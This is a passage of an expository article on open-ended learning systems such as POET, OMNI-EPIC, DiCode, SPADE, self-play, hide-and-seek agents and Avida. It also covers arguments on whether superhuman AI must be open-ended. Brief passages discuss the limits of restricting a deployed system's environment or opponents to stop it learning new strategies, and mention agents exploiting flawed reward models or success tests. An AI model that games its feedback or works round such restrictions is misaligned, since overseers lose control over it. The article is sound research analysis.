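These systems suggest that novelty continues until either the encoding can describe no more new environments or the learner reaches its capacity. Some of the experiments changed one limit while holding the other fixed, so they can help separate the two.

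| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and Enhanced POET | Encoding, novelty measure and transfer test | Walker's body and size of its network | New terrains continued long past the original plateau |
| AdA with two task pools | Number of tasks | Size of the network | Higher scores with more tasks |
| AdA with different networks | Size of the network | Task pool | Higher scores with larger networks |
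| POET with and without transfer | Transfer | Encoding and walker | No extremely challenging terrains without transfer |
| PAIRED and random mazes | How the system chose mazes | Available mazes and design of the agent | Agents solved longer mazes with PAIRED |

Enhanced POET used the same kind of walker as the original POET and went on much longer, so the walker's capacity didn't cause the original's plateau. In AdA, both limits seem to have applied at once, as Hughes and colleagues concluded. One likely reason for the difference is that POET gives each terrain its own specialist, whose network only has to handle that terrain, while AdA is a single agent that has to store everything it learns in one network.

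The last two comparisons show that the rule is incomplete. Without transfer, POET did not reach terrains that its encoding could describe and its walkers could learn to cross. Agents trained on random mazes likewise did worse than the same kind of agent trained with PAIRED. The encoding and the learner limit what a process can discover, but the choice of tasks and the transfer of skills between them affect how close it gets to that limit.

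Tasks matched to a learner's ability can keep new strategies appearing for longer, but not forever. Withholding such tasks from a deployed system might keep it from learning difficult strategies during deployment. In POET, though, a walker trained on other terrains could succeed on one where training from scratch failed. An agent that already has the right skills may not need a gradual series of tasks, so controlling the deployment environment isn't enough if the agent learned those skills in training.

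The designs of POET, PAIRED and AdA are now mainly of historical interest, because newer systems use language models to write environments as code. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still uses regret. In it, one language model both designs environments and tries to solve them. The model writes a hint for each environment, and its reward as a designer is the difference between its scores as a solver with and without the hint. Liu and colleagues say that earlier systems searched small, fixed sets of parameters, whereas a program can describe any environment that a computer can run. Using programs removes the kind of limit that stopped the original POET, but the model still has to be able to write the program and learn from the result.

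## Environments written by language models and world models

Before language models wrote whole environments, researchers used them to choose tasks within existing ones. In *OMNI* (2023), an early example, a language model received a record of the tasks an agent had passed and failed in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, then suggested the next task (Science News, *Can we train AI to be creative?*, 2024). The model could suggest only tasks that the hand-made world already allowed. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction by having the model write the world as well.

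### How OMNI-EPIC works

OMNI-EPIC trains a simulated wheeled robot that can move forward or backward, turn, jump or do nothing. It starts with three tasks described in words and repeats six steps:

1. Look up past tasks. An archive holds each task as a description and a program. OMNI-EPIC picks one at random and retrieves the most similar ones, including tasks the robot failed.
2. Propose a task. A language model reads these examples and describes a new task in words.
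3. Write the environment. A language model turns the description into code that sets up the world, updates it after each action, gives rewards and ends the attempt. It also writes a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and can try again, up to five times.
4. Judge the task. A language model compares it with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
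5. Train the robot. Training starts from the network that learned the most similar task.
6. Test and store. If the robot passes, the task goes into the archive. If it fails, the model revises the environment, for example by simplifying the world. After a set number of failures, the task goes into the archive as a failed one.

The robot learns from the reward, and a separate test checks whether it has succeeded. For the task "run forward", the reward might increase with the robot's speed at each moment, which helps it learn, while the test checks only whether it got past a certain point. The robot never trains on the test, so it has less chance to exploit a mistake in the test.

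The fourth step is needed because a program can describe almost any task, so even with tasks matched to its ability, the robot could spend forever learning to kick a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Faldor and colleagues note that earlier attempts to define interestingness with a formula went wrong when an algorithm optimised the formula. They instead use a language model as a "model of interestingness", reasoning that it has absorbed people's judgements from the text they wrote.

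Clune's laboratory, which built OMNI-EPIC, tried a similar judge in text games. According to Science News, its Intelligent Go-Explore used GPT-4 to pick promising earlier positions to return to. It won 22 of 25 coin-collecting games, while the methods it was compared with won none. Those methods had no archive of positions, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the judge and how much from the archive.

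### Two hundred tasks and two dozen

In OMNI-EPIC's longest run, of 200 iterations, Faldor and colleagues assumed that the robot would master every task instead of training it, because training takes a lot of compute. The starting tasks had no moving objects, but later ones included moving platforms, levers, deliveries and clearing dishes from the tables of a crowded restaurant. The run shows that a language model can keep proposing varied tasks, but not that a robot could learn them.

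The researchers also did five shorter runs with real training. In the one they describe in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1. After the robot had crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, OMNI-EPIC generated a bridge with both, and the robot learned that too. When the robot couldn't push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

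To find out which parts mattered, Faldor and colleagues removed either the archive or every request for interesting tasks. They sorted the tasks from the untrained runs into bins by the similarity of their descriptions and code, and the full system filled significantly more bins than either reduced version. In the trained runs, the full system also scored higher on a stricter form of ANNECS, the count of new environments created and solved that Wang and colleagues devised for POET. The stricter form counts a task only if a language model rates it as interesting. This favours the full system, which has already used a language model to filter out uninteresting tasks. The bin counts are fairer evidence because they don't depend on a language model's ratings of interest.

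### DiCode: practice levels for one game

OMNI-EPIC has no particular goal. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) gave a language model the goal of helping an agent get further in the game Craftax. Players gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and descend through increasingly dangerous floors. Most of the advanced tools require simpler ones first.

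Their system, DiCode, writes practice levels. Each level is a program that sets the starting map and inventory, some of the rules (such as how strong monsters are) and the achievements that complete it. To make a new level, DiCode starts from one that the agent completes at least half the time. It skips any level that already has a variation the agent completes at least a quarter of the time, so that variations of one level don't crowd out the rest. It chooses among the remaining levels with probability proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. DiCode therefore picks a level with a 50% success rate nearly three times as often as one with a 90% rate (0.25 versus 0.09).

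The language model then receives the chosen level and the agent's results, describes a variation and writes its code. About 60% of the programs run. In one case, after the agent had become good at a level that supplied workstations and extra materials for making iron armour, the model wrote a version that removed those supplies and added to the goal.

Mitsides and colleagues trained agents for 2 billion steps, with eight runs per method, and tested them on 1,024 new Craftax worlds. DiCode agents averaged 48.55 points. The best alternative, at 41.59, was ordinary training on random worlds, which did better than three methods that reused or selected worlds. The largest differences were in achievements that depend on earlier ones:

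| Achievement | DiCode | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Enter the second floor below ground | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

The alternatives could vary only the layout of the world, while DiCode could also change the rules and the starting inventory. Much of its lead came from that freedom, since the average fell to 42.82 when the language model could choose goals but not change the world. When it could change the world but received neither a previous level nor the agent's results, the average was 41.12, no better than ordinary training. Smaller language models wrote less useful levels. Every method trained for the same number of steps, but DiCode took about 32 hours and ordinary training about 9, so the experiment doesn't show which would do better in equal time.

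Mitsides and colleagues point out that *p*(1 − *p*) can be high because of luck. A level that the agent wins by chance half the time keeps the highest possible score forever, even though the agent can't learn anything from it. They also acknowledge that every level runs on Craftax's engine, so the language model can rearrange the game but can't add a new kind of physics. OMNI-EPIC has a similar limit because all its worlds run in one physics simulator. Faldor and colleagues suggest removing this limit by letting the model modify the simulator or write a new one.

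### SPADE: documents from outside

SPADE, the 2026 system in which one language model both designs and solves environments, gives the model two further inputs when it designs. One is a memory of past environments that records how much the solver still had to learn from each. The other is a document written by people. For the version that designs games, Liu and colleagues collected 15,000 documents on mathematics and science, and a new environment starts from a passage sampled from them.

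In practice, only 40% of the designer's reward comes from the difference between the solver's scores with and without a hint. The rest is highest for environments that the solver wins 40% to 60% of the time.

Liu and colleagues used SPADE to train models of three sizes for 400 steps, with 24 environments per step, and tested them on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, raised its average score from 50.2 to 58.3. It reached 53.0 when trained instead on a published set of 400 hand-built environments, and 51.4 when trained on a fixed set it had written beforehand. For the smaller models, SPADE's lead over the hand-built set was under two points. Most of the largest model's gain came from reasoning puzzles, and its score in competition mathematics rose by only about one point. In a separate version where the designer wrote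 simulated software tools, the model's score on a test of multi-step tool use rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

Removing parts of SPADE gives more direct evidence about where its variety came from. In the next table, a diversity of 0.68 means that 100 environments were about as varied as 68 completely different ones.

| Version | Diversity of environments | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 0.68 | 58.3 |
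| No outside documents | 0.04 | 53.5 |
| Documents, but no designer training or memory | 0.70 | 40.5 |
| Model before training | – | 50.2 |

Without documents, the designer eventually produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. The score of 53.5 understates the harm this did, because Liu and colleagues report each version's best result. That version peaked near step 111, long before the run of identical mazes, and then declined.

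With documents but without designer training or memory, the system produced environments as varied as the full system's, but the solver ended up worse than it started. Because the experiment removed both at once, it doesn't show which mattered more. In the full system, training reduced the share of the designer's physics environments that gave away the relevant formula in the opening text, from 25% early in training to 5% by the end. It also raised the share of environments that the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time to about a third.

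### Worlds without a program

A world model learns from recordings how scenes change, so nobody has to write the rules. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a scene from a prompt, frame by frame, as a person or an agent moves through it. When DeepMind announced Genie 2 in December 2024, it said such models could give future agents "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds", according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024).

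The latest version, Genie 4, came out as a research preview on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that users can add people or objects while a scene is running, and that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes. That is twice as long as in Genie 3. DeepMind first claimed that Genie 3's scenes stayed consistent for "multiple minutes", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, but in a later talk Google said around a minute, according to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*.

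Two minutes is enough for some kinds of learning, since each of AdA's trials took less than a minute, but it is a problem for stepping stones. An agent that builds a staircase in the first minute needs it to be there in the fifth, and The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* notes that details can still drift in longer simulations.

DeepMind has tested SIMA, its agent for carrying out instructions in virtual worlds, inside Genie 3, and says that Genie 4's worlds could be used to train such agents. A test in a generated world is weaker evidence than a training run, because it doesn't show that the agent learned anything there. *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* (Jackson, 2025) quotes Google as saying that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and only simulates the results of its actions. The goals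 and the test of success therefore have to come from somewhere else. OMNI-EPIC's tests can read a robot's exact position from the simulator, but success in a Genie world has to be judged from the images. Faldor and colleagues found that the vision models of 2024 were not accurate enough for that.

### What the writer leaves out

A programming language can express environments that a language model is very unlikely to write. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that models that generate their own tasks tend to favour tidy ones that resemble their training data. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Science News that language models are "super normie", though he thought this might help by keeping new tasks from becoming too strange. Faldor and colleagues searched online for their generated environments and found no copies, but couldn't rule out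 that the model was reproducing something similar from its training data.

Standard measures of variety can also miss repetition. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) examined R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a language model sets reasoning problems for another. The problems soon stopped differing in ways that mattered to the solver, but standard measures of wording did not detect this. *R-Diverse* and *OCNR* describe the same pattern in self-play more generally, where early gains fade as the problems repeat what the solver already knows. OMNI-EPIC's bins compare text and code, so they too may miss such repetition and overstate the system's variety.

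Giving the model outside examples can lead it to copy them instead. In one experiment in *CompassPlay* (2026), the proposer could see a set of proofs, and its reward depended on how well its tasks matched them. It copied the proofs until the researchers added a reward for novelty.

The judge of interestingness is another weak point, because it was trained on much the same kind of text as the proposer and may have the same blind spots. Soros and Stanley's objection to ranking individuals also applies, since OMNI-EPIC discards tasks that look dull, even though they may be stepping stones to interesting ones.

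Success tests can be wrong as well. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the robot's attempts, and the people agreed with the automatic tests 72.7% of the time. A false pass puts a task in the archive as learned, and later tasks build on a skill the robot doesn't have. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that errors of this kind matter more than errors in the reward. In its experiments on language models that train on their own tasks, a strict check on which tasks entered training kept every version stable, even one that rewarded the model only for agreeing with itself. Without the check, none of the rewards tested prevented collapse.

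### How long the runs lasted

None of these runs was long enough to rule out a plateau. OMNI-EPIC's count of new, solved and interesting tasks was still rising when the computing budget ran out, but the trained run described above had produced only 23 tasks. The original POET's count was also still rising halfway to its plateau.

DiCode wrote at most 750 levels over 75 rounds, and the agent's success rate on them stayed close to 50%, so the supply of suitable levels hadn't run out. But the levels were practice for a fixed game, Craftax, and an agent that mastered it would no longer need them. SPADE's full version was still the strongest late in its 400 steps, while the versions without documents or memory had peaked much earlier. This is good evidence that documents and memory delay a plateau, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks measure performance on fixed tasks, not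 open-ended growth.

### Knowledge entering from outside

Nearly all the outside knowledge in OMNI-EPIC came from human text that the language model had learned from before the run began. Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, told Science News that such systems aren't truly open-ended because the model is static and its inventiveness is limited by the human data behind it. Clune replied, in effect, that a growing archive might make up for this. If each discovery becomes material for the next, the system could eventually go beyond the human data it started from.

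SPADE partly tests Clune's idea. In the one experiment that removed outside text and kept the rest, the system still had a designer that kept learning and a memory of its own past environments, but it ended up repeating one maze. Its own output didn't make up for the missing text. A better archive might have delayed the repetition, since SPADE's memory favoured environments that the solver found hard, whereas OMNI-EPIC's archive comes with a judge that rejects repetition.

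The documents supplied little besides variety. Turning that variety into skill required a designer that responded to what the solver could do. DiCode likewise found that a language model did not help when it had the rules of Craftax but no information about the agent's progress.

SPADE's documents are also a fixed collection, so Hughes and colleagues' argument about fixed data applies to them. The designer writes a new set of 24 environments every four steps. At one document per environment, a full run would use about 2,400 of the 15,000 documents, which is too few to show what happens once the collection contains nothing new. Cutting a system off from new documents would not remove what its language model had already learned, and in OMNI-EPIC that knowledge was enough to produce 200 varied tasks.

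## Other learners as a source of new strategies

An opponent that learns can supply new problems without a designer, a language model or a collection of documents. Each time it improves, a strategy that used to beat it may start to lose, and its rival has to find another. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. The usual version in machine learning is self-play, in which an agent trains against itself or earlier versions of itself. Competing learners set one another a series of tasks, which researchers call an autocurriculum.

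### Change without anything new

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors and trains only against its latest version. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. The third version loses to the first, and the fourth is the same as the first, yet the training record looks like unbroken progress because every version beats the one before it. After 3,000 rounds the agent has still produced only three strategies, and an observer who has watched one full cycle can predict the rest.

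Having more strategies to choose from doesn't necessarily help an agent keep finding new ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a "disc game" in which each strategy is a point on a disc. If the players choose the points (*v*₁, *v*₂) and (*w*₁, *w*₂), the first player's payoff is *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁. There are infinitely many strategies, but the best reply to a point on the edge is the point a quarter-turn clockwise from it. An agent that starts on the edge and keeps switching to the best reply to its current strategy is back where it started after four steps.

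Most games are a mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any symmetric game in which one player's gain is the other's loss splits into a part where skill is ordered and a part that cycles:

φ(*v*, *w*) = [*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)] + *c*(*v*, *w*)

Here φ(*v*, *w*) is the payoff of strategy *v* against *w*, and *f* gives each strategy a rating. The cyclic part, *c*, averages zero for every strategy, so any advantage it gives a strategy over some opponents is offset by a disadvantage against others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which uses the same split in training language models, defines a strategy's rating as its average payoff against a population that contains every strategy equally, and treats whatever the ratings don't explain as cyclic.

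Suppose a war game has three strategies: rush, expand and defend. The payoff is the win rate minus 50 percentage points, and a strategy scores 0 against itself. If rush beats expand by 30 points and loses to defend by 15, its rating is (30 − 15 + 0)/3 = 5. If expand beats defend by 15, defend's rating is 0 and expand's is −5.

| Match | Win rate | Payoff | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
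| Rush against expand | 80% | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Expand against defend | 65% | 15 | −5 | 20 |
| Defend against rush | 65% | 15 | −5 | 20 |

The rush strategy has the highest rating, but an agent trained only against the latest version of itself would still cycle from rush to defend to expand and back to rush. Self-play works reliably only when any strategy that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones.

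The ratings also depend on which strategies are in the population. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was simply better. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, a strategy that looks inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full.

Their remedy is to train a population of agents and keep the old ones. Each useful agent practises against opponents it already beats or ties, which makes it more specialised. Practising against opponents that beat it would make it less specialised, since training rock to beat paper makes it more like scissors. In two games about dividing limited resources, this method produced stronger populations than self-play and the other alternatives did with the same amount of training.

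### The spinning top

How long such a process can keep producing useful strategies may depend on the structure of the game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle, where many styles counter each other, and narrows again towards the best play.

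On this view, learners meet the greatest variety of useful counter-strategies at middling skill. As they approach the best play, they need to counter fewer styles, so competition should produce fewer and fewer new strategies.

To test the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 programs for each of several games, including some programs that tried to lose. They calculated a mixture of programs that no opponent could exploit, set aside the programs in it as the first group, and repeated this with the rest. In the real games, the middle groups were the largest.

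They then trained populations of different sizes, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a critical size reached the best strategy in almost all the real games. No population was large enough to stop the cycling in the disc game, while a single agent was enough in a game with no cyclic part.

A thousand programs are a tiny sample, since even tic-tac-toe has more than 10<sup>567</sup> strategies that behave differently. But records of human play show the same shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in online chess, with no group much larger than 50, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Blotto, where players divide their forces among several battlefields, doesn't have this shape, because its groups keep growing as skill increases.

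Cycles in the middle can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this by giving every strategy an identity number. Two players use their opening moves to tell each other their numbers, look up in a table which of them should win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits of this signalling, so it contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. No learner could finish that cycle, but most of what it learned from it would be useless, because these strategies lose on purpose whenever the table assigns them a loss.

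### AlphaGo and fixed rules

The board and rules of Go stayed the same throughout AlphaGo's self-play, and every move it made had always been available to human players. Experts had not known that some of those moves were good. Other learners can therefore keep new strategies appearing for a long time without enlarging the environment, if it already contains many unexplored strategies.

Self-play suits Go because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. An agent that wins 99.9% of its games against a weak opponent can learn almost nothing from those games because a small improvement hardly changes the results. But Go is finite, so improvement must eventually stop.

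Self-play can also leave weaknesses that other opponents can exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues mention simple strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, and weaknesses that human players found in OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. The developers of AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, trained extra agents called exploiters to look for such weaknesses. A new kind of opponent can thus restart discovery after a learner has stopped finding new strategies through self-play.

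### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put competing learners in a simulated world where, unlike in board games, a player can leave behind a tool for someone else to use. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among random walls and rooms, with three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

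The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders receive 1 point at each step if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if any seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Apart from a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, there are no other rewards, so nothing directly encourages agents to touch a box. Up to six stages followed:

| Stage | What the agents learned | Approximate number of games played |
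|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

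Baker and colleagues expected the fourth stage to be the last. Surfing was possible because the simulator had always let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't on the ground, and a box it was holding would move with it. Nobody had worked out what this allowed, and OpenAI, whose researchers had built the environment, wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies.

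In the fourth strategy, the hiders locked the ramps, which withheld the seekers' ability to move them. The seekers could still climb the ramps, and they eventually responded by bringing a box to one. In the sixth strategy, the hiders prevented this by locking the boxes too, though teams of one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock them all. The researchers reported no seventh strategy. This may be because the sixth, when it succeeds, leaves the seekers with nothing to move, but the researchers didn't test this.

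Competition didn't produce the full sequence of stages under all conditions. When the researchers reduced the randomness of the layouts, fewer stages appeared, and agents sometimes settled on simpler strategies. Agents also never reached the fourth stage when trained with the two smallest batches of experience per update that the researchers tested.

The researchers also tried rewarding agents for reaching situations they had rarely visited, without any hide-and-seek. According to OpenAI, these agents moved objects around without apparent direction, and their interactions became less meaningful as the descriptions of situations grew more detailed. People could more easily recognise the hide-and-seek agents' behaviour as useful, but agents that could build shelters gained only modest advantages when they trained on new tasks that involved moving objects.

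### Evolving with parasites

The hide-and-seek researchers didn't compare learning opponents with fixed ones, so we can't tell from their work how much depends on the opponent continuing to learn. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) made that comparison in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, using self-copying programs in Avida as hosts and parasites.

A host obtains resources by performing at least one of nine logic functions. A parasite can infect a host if both perform the same function, and it then takes 80% of the host's computing time. A function's complexity is the smallest number of NAND operations (a basic logic step) needed to perform it, ranging from one for the simplest functions to five for EQU, which tests whether two inputs are equal. Hosts get no extra resources for performing harder functions.

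EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. The researchers then changed what the parasites could do:

| Parasites | Complexity of the hosts' functions |
|---|---|
| None | Lowest |
| Evolve alongside the hosts | Highest |
| Removed halfway through | Between the two |
| Kept in the same proportions as halfway through an earlier run | Between the two |
| Change as they did in an earlier run, whatever the hosts do | Between the two |
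| One host and one parasite at a time, taking turns to adapt | Same as with no parasites |

The last result helps explain why the hosts didn't switch back and forth between two functions. In the full experiment, parasites often performed four or five functions, so a host that returned to an old function could still be infected. Zaman and colleagues call this the parasites' "memory". When they kept only one parasite at a time, most of this memory disappeared, and so did the increase in complexity.

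Parasites that responded to the hosts had a larger effect than parasites that changed without responding to them. But hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 populations in the replayed version, compared with 12 in the original, so extinction may explain part of the difference. The version with fixed proportions is better evidence because parasites died out in only 3 of its 49 populations. It shows that fixed opponents can push a learner to more complex strategies, though not as far as opponents that adapt.

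The hosts also became better at changing. Mutations that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites.

Complexity could also evolve without other learners. In an earlier Avida study that Zaman and colleagues cite, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations without parasites when the designers gave larger rewards for harder functions. Parasites made this graded reward unnecessary, but they couldn't add a tenth function. When hosts began with EQU instead of the simplest function, their average complexity fell to about the level the others had reached. Parasites sustained complexity at that level, but it stopped rising.

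### Programs written by language models

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar contest in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and alters the warriors. In each round, the system evolves a new warrior to do well against all the previous winners, which stay unchanged.

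Training against one fixed opponent produced specialists. For 96.3% of 294 human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior could beat or tie with it, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them. In the contests with many rounds, run from 96 different starting warriors, later winners did better than earlier ones against human-written warriors they had never faced.

Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in their results against human-written opponents, and results within each run changed more slowly over time, but the warriors' code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The convergence was weak and visible only when they combined many runs.

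Some of the slowdown follows from the method, because each new warrior is a smaller share of the opponents that the next one faces. The tenth winner faces earlier warriors of which one in ten is new, while for the hundredth it would be one in a hundred. But keeping the old opponents also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles, which fell by 77% when each new warrior faced all the earlier ones instead of only the latest winner.

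Core War can in principle run any computation, so its instruction set isn't an obvious limit on new strategies. But these experiments limited each warrior to 100 instructions and the shared memory to 8,000 addresses. The comparison used only scores against a fixed set of human-written warriors, so two different strategies with similar scores would count as the same. The results therefore show convergence in what the warriors could beat, but not necessarily in how they beat it.

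Agents trained together don't always face an opponent that learns. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, trained cooperating teams in StarCraft II against the game's built-in AI. A multi-modal model used video of each team's play to choose that team's next task from a fixed list. After further training on three unfamiliar maps, the teams won 53%, 84% and 76% of their games. Without the video, the figures were 51%, 0% and 21%. The video helped the model choose useful tasks, but the opponents never adapted, and 16 tasks were too few to show whether new strategies would keep appearing. SPADE had a learner on each side, but without its outside documents it still ended up repeating one maze.

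### Progress or cycles

Other learners produce progress when returning to an old strategy no longer works and the environment still contains a better one. Generalist parasites met the first condition in Avida, and the growing list of past winners largely met it in Core War. Remembering past opponents can't meet the second condition. A rock-paper-scissors player that remembers every past opponent can learn to choose each option a third of the time, which nobody can exploit, but it won't find a fourth option because the game has none.

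Agents keep finding new strategies for longer when they can use what other agents have made. In simulated hide-and-seek, shelters gave seekers a reason to use ramps, and a locked ramp gave them a way onto a box. Competition explains why the agents kept searching, but the simulator's objects and physics determined what they could find.

Stopping a deployed system's opponents from learning would only partly remove this source of new strategies, since hosts in Avida still evolved more complex functions against parasites that no longer evolved. It would also be hard outside a laboratory, because the people and other AI systems that a deployed system encounters adapt too. Kumar and colleagues expect language-model systems to begin showing Red Queen dynamics as more of them interact.

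## Whether superhuman AI has to be open-ended

If a superhuman AI has to be open-ended, nobody can have one and also have a system that stops producing new strategies. Hughes and colleagues argue for the first half of that sentence. By superhuman they mean able to do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Their argument has four steps:

1. A superhuman intelligence must find solutions that no human has found.
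2. A model trained on fixed data cannot keep doing that without end.
3. Nobody is likely to collect in advance, at reasonable cost, the experience from which a model could learn to do it.
4. The system must therefore produce its own ideas, test them against some source of evidence, and learn from the results.

### Superhuman without being open-ended

The first step infers how much novelty a system produces from how well it performs, but a system can perform well without producing anything new. If DeepMind had stopped training AlphaGo once it could beat every professional, the last version would have kept winning with a fixed strategy. AlphaGo plays only one game, but a system could also have a wide range of fixed skills.

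The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended is stronger for tasks that consist of finding something new, such as proving theorems or designing drugs, because a system can't be superhuman at research without making discoveries. Whether the argument holds for superhuman AI in general then depends largely on how wide a range of tasks the AI has to perform. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether even humans are truly general, and argues for specialised systems instead.

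Open-endedness also requires learnability, so a system whose inventions no person could understand would not be open-ended to human observers, though it might still outperform everyone. Hughes and colleagues accept that a system can stop being open-ended in this way, and say such a system might also be unsafe. Their argument is therefore more convincing about the superhuman AI people should want than about every superhuman AI people could build.

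### Fixed knowledge and unlimited combinations

The second step relies on the argument that an observer can eventually learn everything there is to learn from a fixed dataset. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) suggest a way around this limit in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*. They hypothesise that a small set of operations, such as retrieving and comparing, can generate an unlimited range of solutions if a system also learns rules for combining them. Ten operations already allow 10 billion different ten-step sequences.

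Most of those sequences would be useless, so their number alone proves little. But an observer who knows all the parts may still be unable to predict what they will produce, just as someone can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing which conjectures follow from them. The second step therefore rules out a model that only imitates its data, but Hughes and colleagues accept that it may not rule out a fixed model connected to a checker.

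Hughes and colleagues point out that any superhuman system will have learned from a finite amount of data, which somebody could in principle have assembled earlier. The third step in their argument is that this is unlikely in practice, because people seldom keep full records of how inventions came about, and because producing novelty for an observer means responding to what that observer has already seen. The lack of records may become less of a problem, since a system that runs its own experiments can log every failure and a later model could train on the log. But somebody would have to build the first such system without such a log.

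### Learning in a closed system

The fourth step leaves open how much evidence has to come from outside. Tom Schaul, who co-wrote the paper with Hughes, examines the extreme case in which none does. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, describes a closed system that contains an agent and everything that gives it feedback. An observer outside measures the agent's performance but can't send the results back in. Schaul argues that the agent can master any desired capability if three conditions hold:

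- Feedback: it tells the agent enough to learn from, and continues to agree with what the observer wants.
- Coverage: the agent keeps generating experience in all the areas the observer cares about.
- Scale: the agent has enough memory and computing power.

In Schaul's thought experiment, an agent writes mathematical proofs, and a program such as Lean checks them. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement in a starting collection. It can also propose smaller results and build on them later. Schaul imagines the agent accumulating results until it proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. He acknowledges that the example avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because mathematics has reliable checkers.

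Elsewhere, feedback is the hardest condition to meet. An agent that relies on feedback to correct its behaviour has no way to correct errors in the feedback itself. Schaul judged that no training method in use in 2024 met the feedback condition. Asking people for their preferences means the system is no longer closed, and a model trained to imitate those preferences has flaws the agent can learn to exploit. He proposes replacing one universal judge with many narrow "language games", each with its own rules and a score that people can trust. He leaves open how to decide reliably which games are worth playing.

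Schaul sets the third condition aside by assuming that computing power can keep growing. A finite system with a fixed rule and no randomness must eventually repeat itself. Endless improvement would therefore require someone to keep adding hardware from outside, even if no information came with it.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse how the other two conditions can fail. They model a loop in which an AI generates candidates, a checker accepts some of them, and the AI retrains on those it has accepted so far. Coverage can fail because early successes crowd out everything else. Take two valid discoveries that were equally likely at the start, one of which the system has already accepted. Let *d* be the logarithm of how many times likelier the system now is to generate the accepted one. In the simplest version of the model, each round of retraining changes *d* as follows:

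*d*ₜ₊₁ = (*d*ₜ + η) / (1 + λ)

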